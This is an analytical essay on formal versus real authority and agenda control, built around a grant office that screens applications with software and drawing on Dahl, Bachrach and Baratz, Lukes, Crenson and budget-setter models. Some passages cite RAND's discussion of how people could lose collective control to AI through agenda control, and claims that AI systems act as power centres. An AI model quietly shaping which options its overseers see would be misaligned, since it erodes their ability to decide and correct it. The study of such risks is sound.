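# Formal Authority and Agenda Control: Who Decides When Someone Else, or a Machine, Does the Filtering

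## The right to decide and control over the decision

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision and to overrule others on it. Agenda control is influence over which options, cases or facts the holder of that right can consider. Often one person has formal authority and another controls the agenda. Political scientists and organisation theorists have studied this separation since the 1950s, and it has become a practical question again as organisations let software sort cases.

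A grant programme shows the difference between the right to decide and control over the decision. Only one official may approve grants, and she has money for 20 of the 1,000 applications that arrive. Her staff read them and pass her 40. She can refuse any of the 40, and nobody in the office can overrule her, but she cannot fund any of the 960 she never sees. Of the 980 unsuccessful applications, she has rejected only 20 herself. Her legal powers do not change when the agency later replaces the staff's first reading with software that scores the applications and forwards the top 40.

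### The terms

The official has formal authority over the grants. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever has the right to make it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the two and models how a badly informed superior comes to approve what a better-informed subordinate suggests. It gives the example of companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. In the grant office, the staff have real authority over the 960 early refusals. The official has real authority over the remaining choice if she reads the files and has her own views about them.

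The *agenda* is the set of files the official actually considers, and their order. An *agenda setter* chooses the options that a decision-maker must accept, reject or choose among, and a *gatekeeper* can stop a matter from reaching her at all. The grant staff are both, but someone can easily hold one role without the other. A mailroom clerk who throws out late applications is a gatekeeper but doesn't propose anything. A consultant can set the official's agenda without blocking any files, by handing her a list of 20 suggested winners while all 1,000 files remain in the cabinet next door.

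A *filter* is any person, procedure or program that selects, ranks or summarises what reaches the decision-maker. A filter that is a program also has a *configurer*, whoever sets its objective, criteria and cut-off. The configurer could be the decision-maker, an engineer in another department, or a vendor whose default settings nobody changed.

### Authority and power in Weber, Simon and Dahl

In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defines power (*Macht*) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He defines *Herrschaft*, which the English version translates as "imperative control", more narrowly as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a particular content. Under what Weber calls legal authority, people obey an impersonal system of rules, and they obey an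 office-holder only within the scope of the office.

Weber distinguished authority (*Herrschaft*) from other kinds of advantage. A bank strong enough to force other banks into a cartel has authority over them only when its managers can give the others orders and expect them to obey. The grant staff have no authority over the official in this sense, because they carry out her orders and give her none. Their advantage fits *Macht* (power) better, though a little awkwardly, because the official has nothing to resist as long as she does not know what she is missing.

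In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Herbert Simon (1951) asked when an employment contract is a more rational choice than a sales contract, and what limits the parties would rationally place on the employer's authority. By his definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a boss has authority over a worker, roughly, if the worker lets the boss choose which of the job's possible actions the worker performs. The worker generally agrees to this only within a subset of those actions, the "area of acceptance". The grants official can tell her staff to use a new scoring form, but if she tells them to shred the complaints of rejected applicants, that order probably falls outside the area.

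The grant office also has a bounded set, the staff's shortlist, but it limits what the boss can choose, whereas Simon's worker limits what the boss may command. Nobody asked her to agree to the shortlist file by file. She can still pick about 138 billion different sets of 20 from the 40 files, but none of them includes an application from the other 960.

Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power* comes closer than Weber or Simon to describing what the staff have. Dahl starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, since they were going to do so anyway.

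Dahl then put the idea into probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ the probability of the same response if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and with probability 0.1 without one. Then M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power relation, whatever A's title. Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that some connection exist between them.

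The condition about timing led him to a case very similar to the grant office. At the imaginary XYZ Corporation, the president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once. An observer who investigates learns that the head of sales had first proposed each policy to the president. An observer who relied on the organisation chart would have studied the president rather than the head of sales.

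Two features of Dahl's measure matter once software does the filtering. M does not depend on what A intended, so a carelessly written rule can give A as much power as one designed to manipulate. Dahl also confined the relation to people, among whom he counted groups, roles and offices. On his account, a scoring program is a means by which somebody else has power over the official, and has no power over her itself. His reason was practical, since human relations were quite enough to handle, and not everyone keeps to the restriction. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and allows AI systems to be members of the coalitions that decide, alongside people.

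### A test for any filter

Dahl's definition yields a test that works for both staff and software. The first step is to change the filter's criteria while holding the official's preferences fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. The second is to change her preferences while holding the criteria fixed, and see whether the outcome changes then.

In an example with invented numbers, a new charity applies without three years of audited accounts, and the staff forward no application that lacks them. The probability that the charity gets no grant is 1. Without the rule, the charity would have made the 40 and the official would have funded it half the time, so the probability of no grant would fall to 0.5. The accounts rule therefore has an M of 0.5 over this application. If the rule stays and the official becomes enthusiastic about new charities, the charity still gets nothing, so the official's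 views make no difference to this application.

For an application among the 40, both answers can be yes, because either new criteria or a change in her taste might rule it out. So "who controls the grants?" has no single answer for the whole programme, and is better asked about each application or class of applicants.

The test can also show that control of the filter does not give control of the outcome, even when the filter removes 96 per cent of applications. The official receives twice as many files as she has grants to give. If new criteria replace only files she would have refused, and add none that she prefers to her chosen 20, the shortlist changes but the grants stay the same. This is likely when the staff know and share her priorities.

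A weakness of the test is that its result depends on which alternative the filter is compared with. Almost any filter changes who gets money when compared with an absurd one, such as forwarding only the applications in green ink. The comparison has to be with criteria that somebody could really have adopted, such as last year's or the ones the official would have written. Having no filter is a poor baseline if nobody has time to read 1,000 applications.

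A positive result also doesn't settle whose control it is. If the official wrote the criteria and checks that the program applies them, she is the configurer, and the 960 refusals are hers in substance. If she inherited the settings, the refusals reflect somebody else's choices. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, generalises this point. Drawing on Weber, he argues that AI agents have no ambitions of their own and so become instruments of whoever controls their objective, their permitted actions and the data they rely on. On his account, power in the organisation moves to wherever these are set, even if the settings are only an undocumented mixture of vendor defaults and engineers' decisions. Shariff is an independent researcher who presents his framework as a proposal that has yet to be tried. The argument holds only if a program does what its configurer intended, and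 a program trained on past awards may apply criteria that nobody wrote down or would defend. The configurer could still have changed the settings, but calling that "control" overstates it.

The informal saying "power changes interface" describes the grant case. The office stays the same, but applicants now win or lose at the shortlist rather than at the official's desk. "Interface" here means the place where a case is decided, with or without a screen. *From search engines to AI agents* (Ortiz-Freuler and Castells, 2026) treats control of search engines, social media and AI agents as a contest between governments and companies such as Google and TikTok. That is a different subject, though the two can overlap, since a search engine also ranks. But a grants office can run its filter entirely on paper, and a software company can own the screen while its customer sets the cut-off.

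### Excluding, ranking, summarising, proposing

"Filtering" covers four operations that leave the official in quite different positions.

Excluding an application puts it out of the grants official's reach. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority begins here, before any final decision, when merit is turned into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Such exclusion is the core of what the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agenda control. An AI casts no vote but shapes the options people see, and people do not know about the options it leaves out. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of three ways in which people could lose collective control to AI. The others are automating people out of decisions and letting AI systems into the deciding group. He offers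 no measured case, and his description of the process as "practically invisible" is too strong for some offices. The grants official may well know that 1,000 applications came in and see that 960 are missing, but she has no idea which of those deserved a second look.

Ranking leaves all 1,000 files in the system, and she is free to open number 700. But if she stops partway down the list, ranking works like exclusion for the files below that point. How far she reads depends on her working day as much as on the program.

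A summary replaces the file with a page or a single score. The official may now cover many more than 40 applications, but she judges each on conclusions that someone else drew from it. She can reject an application, but she has no way of knowing whether the summary was wrong. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework for research teams that include AI systems, hold that human approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. An official who receives only the summary cannot inspect the evidence, so her approval does not meet the first condition.

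A proposal gives her an answer, in the form of 20 names and a line for her signature. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) infers from Aghion and Tirole's distinction that a system which drafts the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. How much authority it acquires depends on things outside the proposal, chiefly whether she may swap names on the list and what happens to the money if she rejects the list.

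One program can do all four. It reduces each application to a score, orders the applications by score, keeps the top 40 and marks the best 20 as recommended. It still helps to distinguish the operations, because changing one may not affect the others. If the agency keeps the top 60 instead of the top 40, it excludes fewer people, but the ranking stays the same.

A scheme from human-factors research instead follows the stages of a task. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguish information acquisition, information analysis, the selection of decisions and actions, and the implementation of actions, each of which can be automated to varying degrees. Ranking and summarising would both count as analysis, although ranking leaves the whole file open to the official and summarising may not. Proposing matches the selection of a decision. Implementation, here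 paying out the grant, has no counterpart among the filtering operations because it comes after the decision.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statutes and organisation charts are good evidence of formal authority because they establish who had the right to decide and what procedure they had to follow. They provide almost no evidence of who controlled the decision.

Dahl explained why records of decisions can mislead about who has influence. With James March and David Nasatir, he ranked 34 US senators by influence, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954. There was no systematic record of what the senators had done before each vote, so the three took the vote itself as a sign of the senator's earlier position. Dahl saw that this method would fail for what he called a chameleon, a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will go and votes with it. Such a senator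 would come out at the top of the ranking without influencing anyone. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz later objected that recorded decisions also omit issues that never came up for decision.

The chameleon problem also arises in the grant office. Suppose the official approves the staff's top 20 every year. She may be rubber-stamping, or the staff may have learned her tastes so well that they send up what she would have picked from the full thousand. In the second case, the staff are the chameleons and the influence is hers. Approval rates are the same in both cases, which weakens one of the warning signs that RAND proposes to track, how often people override an AI recommendation. A falling override rate could reflect growing deference or better recommendations. Boudreaux would also track how much time people have to decide and how wide the AI's remit has become, which would help to distinguish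 these explanations but not settle the matter.

Formal models can show that a filter must control the outcome under stated conditions, or that it cannot, but they do not show how often those conditions hold. In a laboratory, an experimenter can use payments to assign people their preferences and then change only the agenda, which is almost exactly the counterfactual test. However, students choosing among options for small sums differ from officials with careers and a backlog. Field studies observe human gatekeepers in their real setting, but researchers usually have to infer the preferences.

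An auditor with access to the screening software can rerun it on the same 1,000 applications under different criteria and list exactly which files enter and leave the 40. Human readers can't repeat a past screening with only one rule changed. But the rerun covers only half of the test, because it shows how the shortlist would have changed and not whether the grants would have. To learn that, someone has to show the official the new files and see what she decides.

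## The dispute over whether keeping issues off the agenda is power

Dahl's definition of power fits a filter well, but when he studied New Haven, Connecticut, he looked for power in decisions that people openly fought over. *Who Governs?*, his 1961 book on the city, covers urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Critics objected that the strongest groups in a city may never need to win a dispute if they can prevent it. Political scientists then argued for more than a decade about whether that is power and whether a researcher could detect it.

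### New Haven and the first face of power

Lukes (2021), in *Power A Radical View*, describes Dahl's method, which he thinks is too narrow. For each decision, Dahl noted who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had proposed an option that failed. Dahl counted these as successes and defeats, and considered the people with the largest share of successes the most influential.

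Dahl needed open disagreement to see whose wishes counted. If the mayor, the bankers and the teachers all want a new school, its construction doesn't show which of them could have got it built if the others had opposed it. Dahl and his colleagues became known as pluralists because they concluded that power in New Haven was spread among different groups. Lukes grants that the method does not guarantee this conclusion. If one clique had won every dispute, the count would have shown it.

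The count starts only once somebody has made a proposal, and the critics focused on what happens before that. Mayor Richard Lee ran New Haven's redevelopment with the help of a Citizens Action Commission full of prominent business people, who did not object to his plans. Dahl took their lack of objection as one piece of evidence that business did not control the programme. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) suggested instead that the commission, or the interests behind it, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would have objected to.

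Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, defended Dahl. He had observed Lee directly, and he thought the people of New Haven understood better than Dahl's critics that the commission served the mayor. He also showed that the programme was large, at $790.25 per resident in 1966 by one measure, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Its size shows that Lee was not timid, but it fits both readings, because downtown business owners may well have wanted redevelopment.

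### Safe issues and the second face

E. E. Schattschneider had already supplied the critics' main idea in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). He held that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the "mobilization of bias", and that some issues are therefore kept out of politics.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that people can exercise power by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues. The result is a *nondecision*, in which a grievance never becomes an issue that calls for a decision. A nondecision differs from a decision to do nothing. A council makes a decision when it votes down a smoke ordinance, but it may never face the question if everyone who dislikes the smoke thinks asking is pointless.

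Their example came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints. They kept quiet, though nobody had ruled against them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Wolfinger later pointed out that in the same study, anticipation also worked in the other direction. When a local club gathered enough support for a measure, the village board gave way because it feared the club would run rival candidates.

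The 1962 article also proposed an order of work for researchers. They should first study the institution's dominant values, rules and procedures to establish how these are biased. Next they should find out who gains and who loses from the bias, and how those who gain keep threatening issues off the agenda. Only after that should they turn to the open contests that Dahl started with, because they can then tell which of those contests were important. In the grant office, a researcher would first ask which charities benefit from the rule requiring three years of audited accounts and who defends it, and would study the 20 awards last.

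Bachrach and Baratz defined power more narrowly than many people who cite them. In their 1963 article, A has power over B only if their wishes conflict and B gives way for fear of a sanction. A soldier who halts at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries is not under the sentry's power, even if the sentry's gun is loaded. If B gives way without realising that anyone has made a demand, they call it manipulation and class it with force. The grants official who doesn't know what her staff left out is in a position close to B's. By these definitions, a hidden filter gives the staff no power over her, though manipulation is also a concern. Lukes notes that their 1970 book *Power and Poverty* also uses "power" broadly, for every form of successful control, and the phrase "second face" makes most sense with that broad meaning.

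### Lukes and the shaping of wants

Lukes argued in a short 1974 book that this still did not go far enough. Dahl looked for open conflict, and Bachrach and Baratz looked for at least a hidden grievance. But people can also exercise power by shaping what others perceive and want, so that those others accept their place and never form a grievance. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power, and one of his examples is John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women who came to see their subjection as natural. A mild version in the grant office would be if the founders of some small charities had always assumed that public money is for large, established organisations. They would have no grievance about the accounts rule because they would never have thought of applying.

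Lukes has since corrected part of the argument. He had defined power as affecting people against their interests, but now calls that a mistake because a powerful person can also serve other people's interests. He also now treats power as a capacity that someone can have without ever using.

In his 2025 preface, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes sorts the three dimensions of power by how easily an observer can see them. The first is overt, the second is covert but investigation can uncover it, and the third cannot be observed directly. He also describes a way to control an agenda without selecting issues. A government can launch so many measures at once that its opponents cannot concentrate on any of them. His example is the first weeks of the second Trump administration. The grant staff could do something similar by delivering all 1,000 files on the afternoon before the deadline.

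### Crenson's missing issue

Wolfinger complained in 1971 that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, published the same year, remains the best-known attempt at such research.

Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an ordinance against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Pollution could not explain the 13-year delay, so Crenson looked for the explanation in local politics.

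One large difference between the cities was who owned the mills. U.S. Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Yet Crenson found U.S. Steel hardly took part in Gary's pollution debate. Its executives agreed that the air was bad but committed to nothing. By his account, the company did not need to do more, because local people expected it to object and did not want to provoke it. Dahl's method would have given U.S. Steel a score close to zero, since the company proposed little and vetoed nothing.

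East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done under different owners, which Gary's own records cannot show. But a comparison of two cities cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effects of their other differences. Gary also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. A party that depends on handing out jobs and favours may have little interest in clean air, because it cannot distribute clean air to individual supporters.

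The comparison also does not rule out that people in Gary valued steel jobs more than clean air. Lukes thought informed citizens would obviously rather not be poisoned, but he assumed that cleaner air would not raise unemployment, which is a big assumption in a city with one dominant employer. Residents who feared the company would have been as quiet as those who agreed with it, so telling them apart would require evidence of what they thought in private.

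Crenson also analysed 51 cities statistically, and found that pollution did worse as an issue where industry had a reputation for power. A coincidence is less likely across 51 cities than across two. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) admired the ingenuity of this analysis but complained that the cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts", so that a study of community power no longer examined any community.

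Debnam also held that inaction concerns community power only if somebody intended it. Dahl's measure requires an act, though not an intention, and U.S. Steel's part in Gary was largely inaction. The case is easier to describe with Lukes's later view of power as a capacity. The company could have hurt the city, people knew this, and they behaved accordingly. Two cities are too few to establish whether that knowledge caused the delay.

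### Whether anyone can observe a nondecision

Wolfinger considered the concept useless for research. He thought it rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were difficult or impossible to collect. He also thought researchers could not determine who had power from the data they could collect.

*Power and Poverty* defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that this seems to mean decision-makers commit a nondecision every time they win. It is hard to think of anything in city politics that the definition would exclude. In their Baltimore field research for the book, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even counted a business association's support for racial integration,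 on the ground that it helped to keep moderate and militant black residents divided.

The more general objection is that a nondecision is a "nonevent". If nothing happened, a researcher has nothing to observe and cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Bachrach and Baratz handled the first problem much better than the second.

Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated this objection in 1963. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that an observer can find the grievance and the rules and values that hold it back. The Springdale case supports their claim, since Vidich and Bensman did learn of the administrators' complaints. By 1970 Bachrach and Baratz had added that nondecisions are themselves decisions, and so observable, even if the people who make them are not consciously excluding anyone.

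Debnam replied that the ordinary study of decisions can then provide everything the concept requires. He also accused them of confusing covert control, in which somebody secretly blocks a demand, with a mobilization of bias, which may exist without anyone directing it and can even work against the people in charge.

Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam had contradicted himself by saying both that researchers could observe such acts with ordinary methods and that the acts were nonevents, which nobody can observe. They seem to be right, since a committee chair putting a petition in a drawer is an event with a date and possibly a witness. But Debnam is also right that a researcher can study what the chair did without any new theory.

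Their broader answer was that he had missed the purpose of the concept. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* argues that in a reasonably stable political system, power belongs mainly to those who shape or reinforce its norms, precedents and institutions, rather than to those who make decisions or set agendas. This is a surprising position for the two people most closely associated with agenda control. Applied to the grant office, it means that the staff who enforce the accounts rule matter less than whoever made audited accounts the mark of a serious charity. That may be true, but it is much harder to test. The agency can measure the rule's effect by suspending it for a year and seeing who gets funded, but there is no similar way to test the influence of whoever established the standard.

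The reply does little to solve the second problem, the missing comparison. Springdale's administrators might have lost even if they had spoken up, so knowing that they had a grievance does not show how much the town's rules harmed them. Bachrach and Baratz also advised against relying on direct questions, since people may be unaware of a nondecision or want to conceal it, which left them with few ways to find out. Wolfinger reported in his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971) that Frederick Frey, who was more sympathetic to the concept, agreed with him that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory.

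They accepted one limit themselves, writing in 1968 that if everybody in a community holds the same beliefs, no one can tell whether the consensus is genuine. By 1975 they suspected that their idea of interests, which depended on what people themselves felt, was too narrow for such cases. The objection therefore seriously weakens claims about wants that nobody has. Claims about complaints that people have made, or would admit to in an interview, are much less vulnerable, provided that the researcher can also find a comparable city, such as East Chicago, where the issue did reach the agenda.

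### What a log of rejections can settle

Screening software can keep every application it rejects, with the score and the rule responsible. For those applications, the nonevent objection largely disappears. The grant office would have 960 dated rejections, which a researcher could count by type of charity and by rule, and an auditor could re-examine. Much of the bias here is in a settings file, whereas Bachrach and Baratz had to infer a town's bias from its values and customs.

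But the log only records applications that are submitted. Suppose that 200 young charities want a grant but lack the three years of accounts the rule requires. If the agency keeps the rule secret, all 200 apply and the log records 200 rejections. If it publishes the rule, perhaps only 10 apply. No young charity gets any money either way, yet the second log makes the rule look 20 times less important, so a low count of rejections is poor evidence that the rule is harmless. Publishing the rule is still the decent thing to do, because it saves 190 charities a wasted application.

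The 190 are in the same position as the people in Gary who saw no point in raising the smoke problem. A researcher could look for them in a public register of charities or in applications from before the rule existed, or could compare the district with a neighbouring one that has no such rule. That comparison would repeat Crenson's design and share its weakness, since the districts may differ in other ways.

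Even a detailed log leaves out some demands. A web form that refuses to submit without an upload turns applicants away before the log records them. A charity that needs money to pay off a debt may find that the form only accepts new projects, and close the page. A founder who has never imagined that public money could be for people like her leaves no trace in any system, so the log is no help in studying Lukes's third dimension.

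### The proposed fourth face

Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, a Columbia University discussion paper, that AI has added a fourth face to these three. They use "pre-emptive power" to mean influence that works by anticipating what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance.

They say a system has "anticipatory influence" if it shapes the information, options and expectations with which others respond to the world. This becomes pre-emptive power when the system can also act on its forecasts, either alone or in close coordination with people. Such a system predicts what may happen, ranks the possibilities by importance, puts resources and defaults in place, and then acts once certain conditions hold. In their account, a forecast that only appears in a report has limited power, but it matters far more once somebody connects it to an alert, a queue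 or an automatic response.

Much of this is the second face of power under another name. Their examples include the cases at the top of an investigator's queue and the patients shown as high-risk on a doctor's screen, both of which result from ranking. They want leaders to ask who framed the system's objectives and set its thresholds, which amounts to asking who the configurer is. They stress that this power operates before anyone makes a visible decision, but a nondecision can also do that by stifling a demand before anyone voices it.

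Anticipation is not new either. Springdale's village board acted to head off a challenge, and the 1963 article discussed what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". Tumin and Edelmann reply, in effect, that the older theories assumed a world that people had made and that changed at roughly human speed. Speed does make the filter harder to supervise, because no official can review a choice that takes milliseconds, but it does not make the filter a different form of power.

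A nondecision holds back a demand that somebody has or might soon have. A predictive system can also affect someone who has not asked for anything, because of a forecast about that one person or organisation. Suppose the grant agency's software predicts that a particular charity will get into financial trouble, and drops it from the list of those invited to apply next year. The charity has neither applied nor been refused. Officials have always done this to a few organisations they knew and distrusted, but a program can check every charity in the country every night. It also becomes harder to find out what would have happened without the filter, because nobody can observe whether a charity that never got the money would have misspent it.

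Their definition also covers systems that act themselves, such as a vehicle that changes its route or a trading program that moves a portfolio. This is delegation more than agenda control, because no separate decision-maker remains for the filter to influence. The question is then who gave the system permission to act and who can withdraw it. Using one label for both hides a practical difference. An official who distrusts her shortlist can ask for the other files, but seeing them would not reverse a payment the system has already made.

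Tumin and Edelmann repeat the claim in *AI Power at Tempo*, a follow-up from May 2026, and apply their framework to eight cases in areas that include policing, healthcare and software engineering. Cases can show that the framework is useful, but to establish a fourth face, one of them would have to contain an outcome that the other three faces together cannot explain. The best candidate is action on a forecast before any demand exists, and even that looks like very early agenda control.

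Writers also disagree about whose power it would be. Lukes, in the 2025 preface, attributes social power to individual or collective agents, not to machines or algorithms. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), by contrast, argue that certain advanced AI systems already function as centres of power in their own right, and they want policymakers to treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. Tumin and Edelmann take a position in between, placing pre-emptive power in combinations of software, people and rules, which they say always reflect earlier choices about design and control. The dispute changes very little for the grant office, where somebody can still lower the cut-off in the settings. It would matter much more for a system whose criteria nobody had chosen or could change.

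## Models of proposal power and gatekeeping

The argument over nondecisions stalled because nobody could observe what Gary would have done without U.S. Steel. A formal model avoids this problem because the modeller specifies what everyone wants and which rules they follow, then works out the result with one agenda setter, a different one, or none. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, but readers can see what those assumptions are.

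### The budget setter

In the 1970s, the standard theory of local spending predicted that a town would get the budget its median voter wanted. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ranked by the size of the budget they prefer. Two candidates competing for office would move towards that voter's preferred budget, because a majority prefers it to any other.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that in many towns a school superintendent or a public works bureau proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no with no rival figure on the ballot. If they vote no, the town gets the *reversion point*, a fallback budget that the law specifies in advance, such as zero or last year's spending. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer, or *setter*, wants the largest budget that can pass.

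Their proof covers a wide class of preferences, but the logic is easiest to follow if each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal. Suppose the median voter's ideal is 100 and the reversion point r is 60. If the proposal fails, the budget will be 40 below her ideal, so she will accept any budget from 60 to 140. The setter proposes 140. Every voter whose ideal is above 100 is also closer to 140 than to 60, and together with the median voter they make a majority.

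The same steps work for any r below 100. A no vote leaves the median voter 100 − r below her ideal, so she tolerates an equal distance above it, and the largest budget that can pass is

100 + (100 − r) = 200 − r.

The setter gets a budget of 110 when r is 90, 140 when r is 60 and 180 when r is 20. The median voter is indifferent between each of these budgets and r. Romer and Rosenthal assume that she then votes yes; if she didn't, the setter would ask for slightly less. If r is 100 or more, the setter gains nothing. With r at 120, for example, the median voter accepts only budgets between 80 and 120, so the setter can do no better than 120.

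The median voter gains nothing from the deal, since 140 is as far from her ideal as 60. Her right to refuse protects her against anything worse than the reversion point, and the setter gets all the gains beyond that.

### Why a worse fallback helps the setter

The lower the reversion point, the more voters lose by rejecting the proposal. If a town's schools will close unless a budget passes, voters will accept an extravagant one.

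This led Romer and Rosenthal to the seemingly perverse conclusion that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without their approval. If the law raises r from 20 to 90, the approved budget falls from 180 to 110, which is much closer to what the median voter wants. They made the same point about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made agencies justify the entire funding of federal programmes every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but if a majority would hate to lose a programme, a fallback of zero strengthens the agency's threat and may raise its budget.

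The grants official can face the same problem. Suppose the staff hand her a list of 20 names on the last day of the financial year, and the agency loses the money if she does not sign. She will sign any list she prefers to making no grants. If she could carry the money over to the next month, the staff would have to offer a list she prefers to waiting. She has the same right to refuse in both cases, but the deadline can lead her to accept a list she would otherwise reject, so whoever sets it may have as much influence as the staff who write the list.

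The figure of 200 − r depends on several assumptions. The setter makes a single proposal and knows what the voters want, everybody votes, and nobody can amend the proposal or offer another. The law, not the setter, fixes the reversion point.

Some of these assumptions can change without weakening the argument much. If the setter has an ideal of his own, say 130, he proposes 130 whenever he could have passed more. The voter whose approval he needs is not always the median voter. Romer and Rosenthal give an example with three voters and an old bridge that must come down before a new one can go up. As the condition of the old bridge improves, the voter he needs changes several times, because the three differ in how much overspending they will tolerate. The approved spending still falls as the old bridge gets better.

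Repeated votes matter more. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) considers setters who can try again after a defeat, as school districts in Oregon could. A setter who wants the largest budget but cannot predict turnout should start high and lower the proposal after each defeat, because a favorable turnout might pass the high figure. Voters in the model never reject a high budget to wait for a lower one, though real voters who noticed the pattern would have good reason to.

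Most of the setter's power comes from the ban on amendments. Under a *closed rule*, the deciding body may only accept or reject a proposal, while under an *open rule* it may also amend it. If the setter proposes 140 under an open rule, someone can move to replace 140 with 100, and a majority will agree. The amended budget then beats the reversion point of 60, so the setter has put the subject on the agenda but no longer controls the amount.

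### Gates and vetoes

Suppose spending is now 120 and the legislature works under an open rule, so any bill that reaches the floor ends at 100. A committee chair who is only a gatekeeper can send the bill to the floor or block it.

A chair whose ideal is 115 keeps the matter off the floor, because the status quo of 120 is only 5 away, while the floor would choose 100, which is 15 away. A chair whose ideal is 105 is closer to 100 and lets the matter through. The dividing line is 110, halfway between the two outcomes. Neither chair can get their own ideal this way, because a gatekeeper can only choose between the status quo and whatever the floor will do. If the chair at 115 could make a proposal under a closed rule, he would propose 115, and it would pass because the median member prefers it to 120.

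If the chair instead has a veto, the floor first passes a bill, and the chair either accepts it or restores 120. The chair prefers 115 and will accept anything from 110 to 120, so the floor passes 110, the figure in that range closest to what it wants.

| The chair's right | Result if the chair wants 115 | Result if the chair wants 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, with an open rule on the floor | 120 | 100 |
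| Veto over a finished bill | 110 | 100 |
| Proposal under a closed rule | 115 | 105 |

The gate is a poor arrangement for the chair at 115. He is 5 away from his ideal at both 120 and 110, so the gate gives him nothing that the veto doesn't, and it leaves the median member 10 worse off. Both would prefer a bill at 111 to the status quo, but under the gate the chair cannot trust the floor to stop there.

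Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, show that in two-stage models of this kind, replacing a person's gatekeeping right with an ordinary veto can generally make some people better off without making anyone worse off. It is therefore puzzling that a majority that writes its own rules would ever allow gatekeeping. Part of their answer is that codified gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent in the governmental institutions they surveyed, although political scientists routinely include them in models.

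The survey covers written rights, so it is compatible with a great deal of gatekeeping in practice. Nobody in the grant office has a legal right to withhold an application, but the 960 are never considered because the official has no time to read them. A legislature might tolerate informal gatekeeping for a similar reason. It has to finish a bill before anyone can veto it, and that takes time, which the arithmetic above does not count.

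An agency could still turn some of its filter's gates into vetoes. For example, it could let the official choose winners before it applies the rule on audited accounts, then withhold payment from any winner without three years of accounts. She would see which awards the rule had blocked, and might find a version that satisfied it, such as a smaller grant that requires only one year of accounts. This would work for a handful of rules at most, because each rule moved to the end leaves her with more applications to read.

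### Sequences of votes

If a setter can call several votes, the outcome depends heavily on how many issues are at stake. On a single scale, further votes help the majority, at least when voters consider only the current choice. Once a budget of 140 has replaced one of 60, only budgets closer to 100 can beat it, and any budget that beats those must be closer still.

With two or more issues, there is usually no such anchor. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies and three voters, who rank the policies from best to worst as follows.

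| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

Voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to Z, voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X. If policy Z is in force and the setter wants W, he proposes Y, then X, then W, and wins each vote by two to one. Although everyone votes honestly, the group moves from Z to W, which all three voters consider worse.

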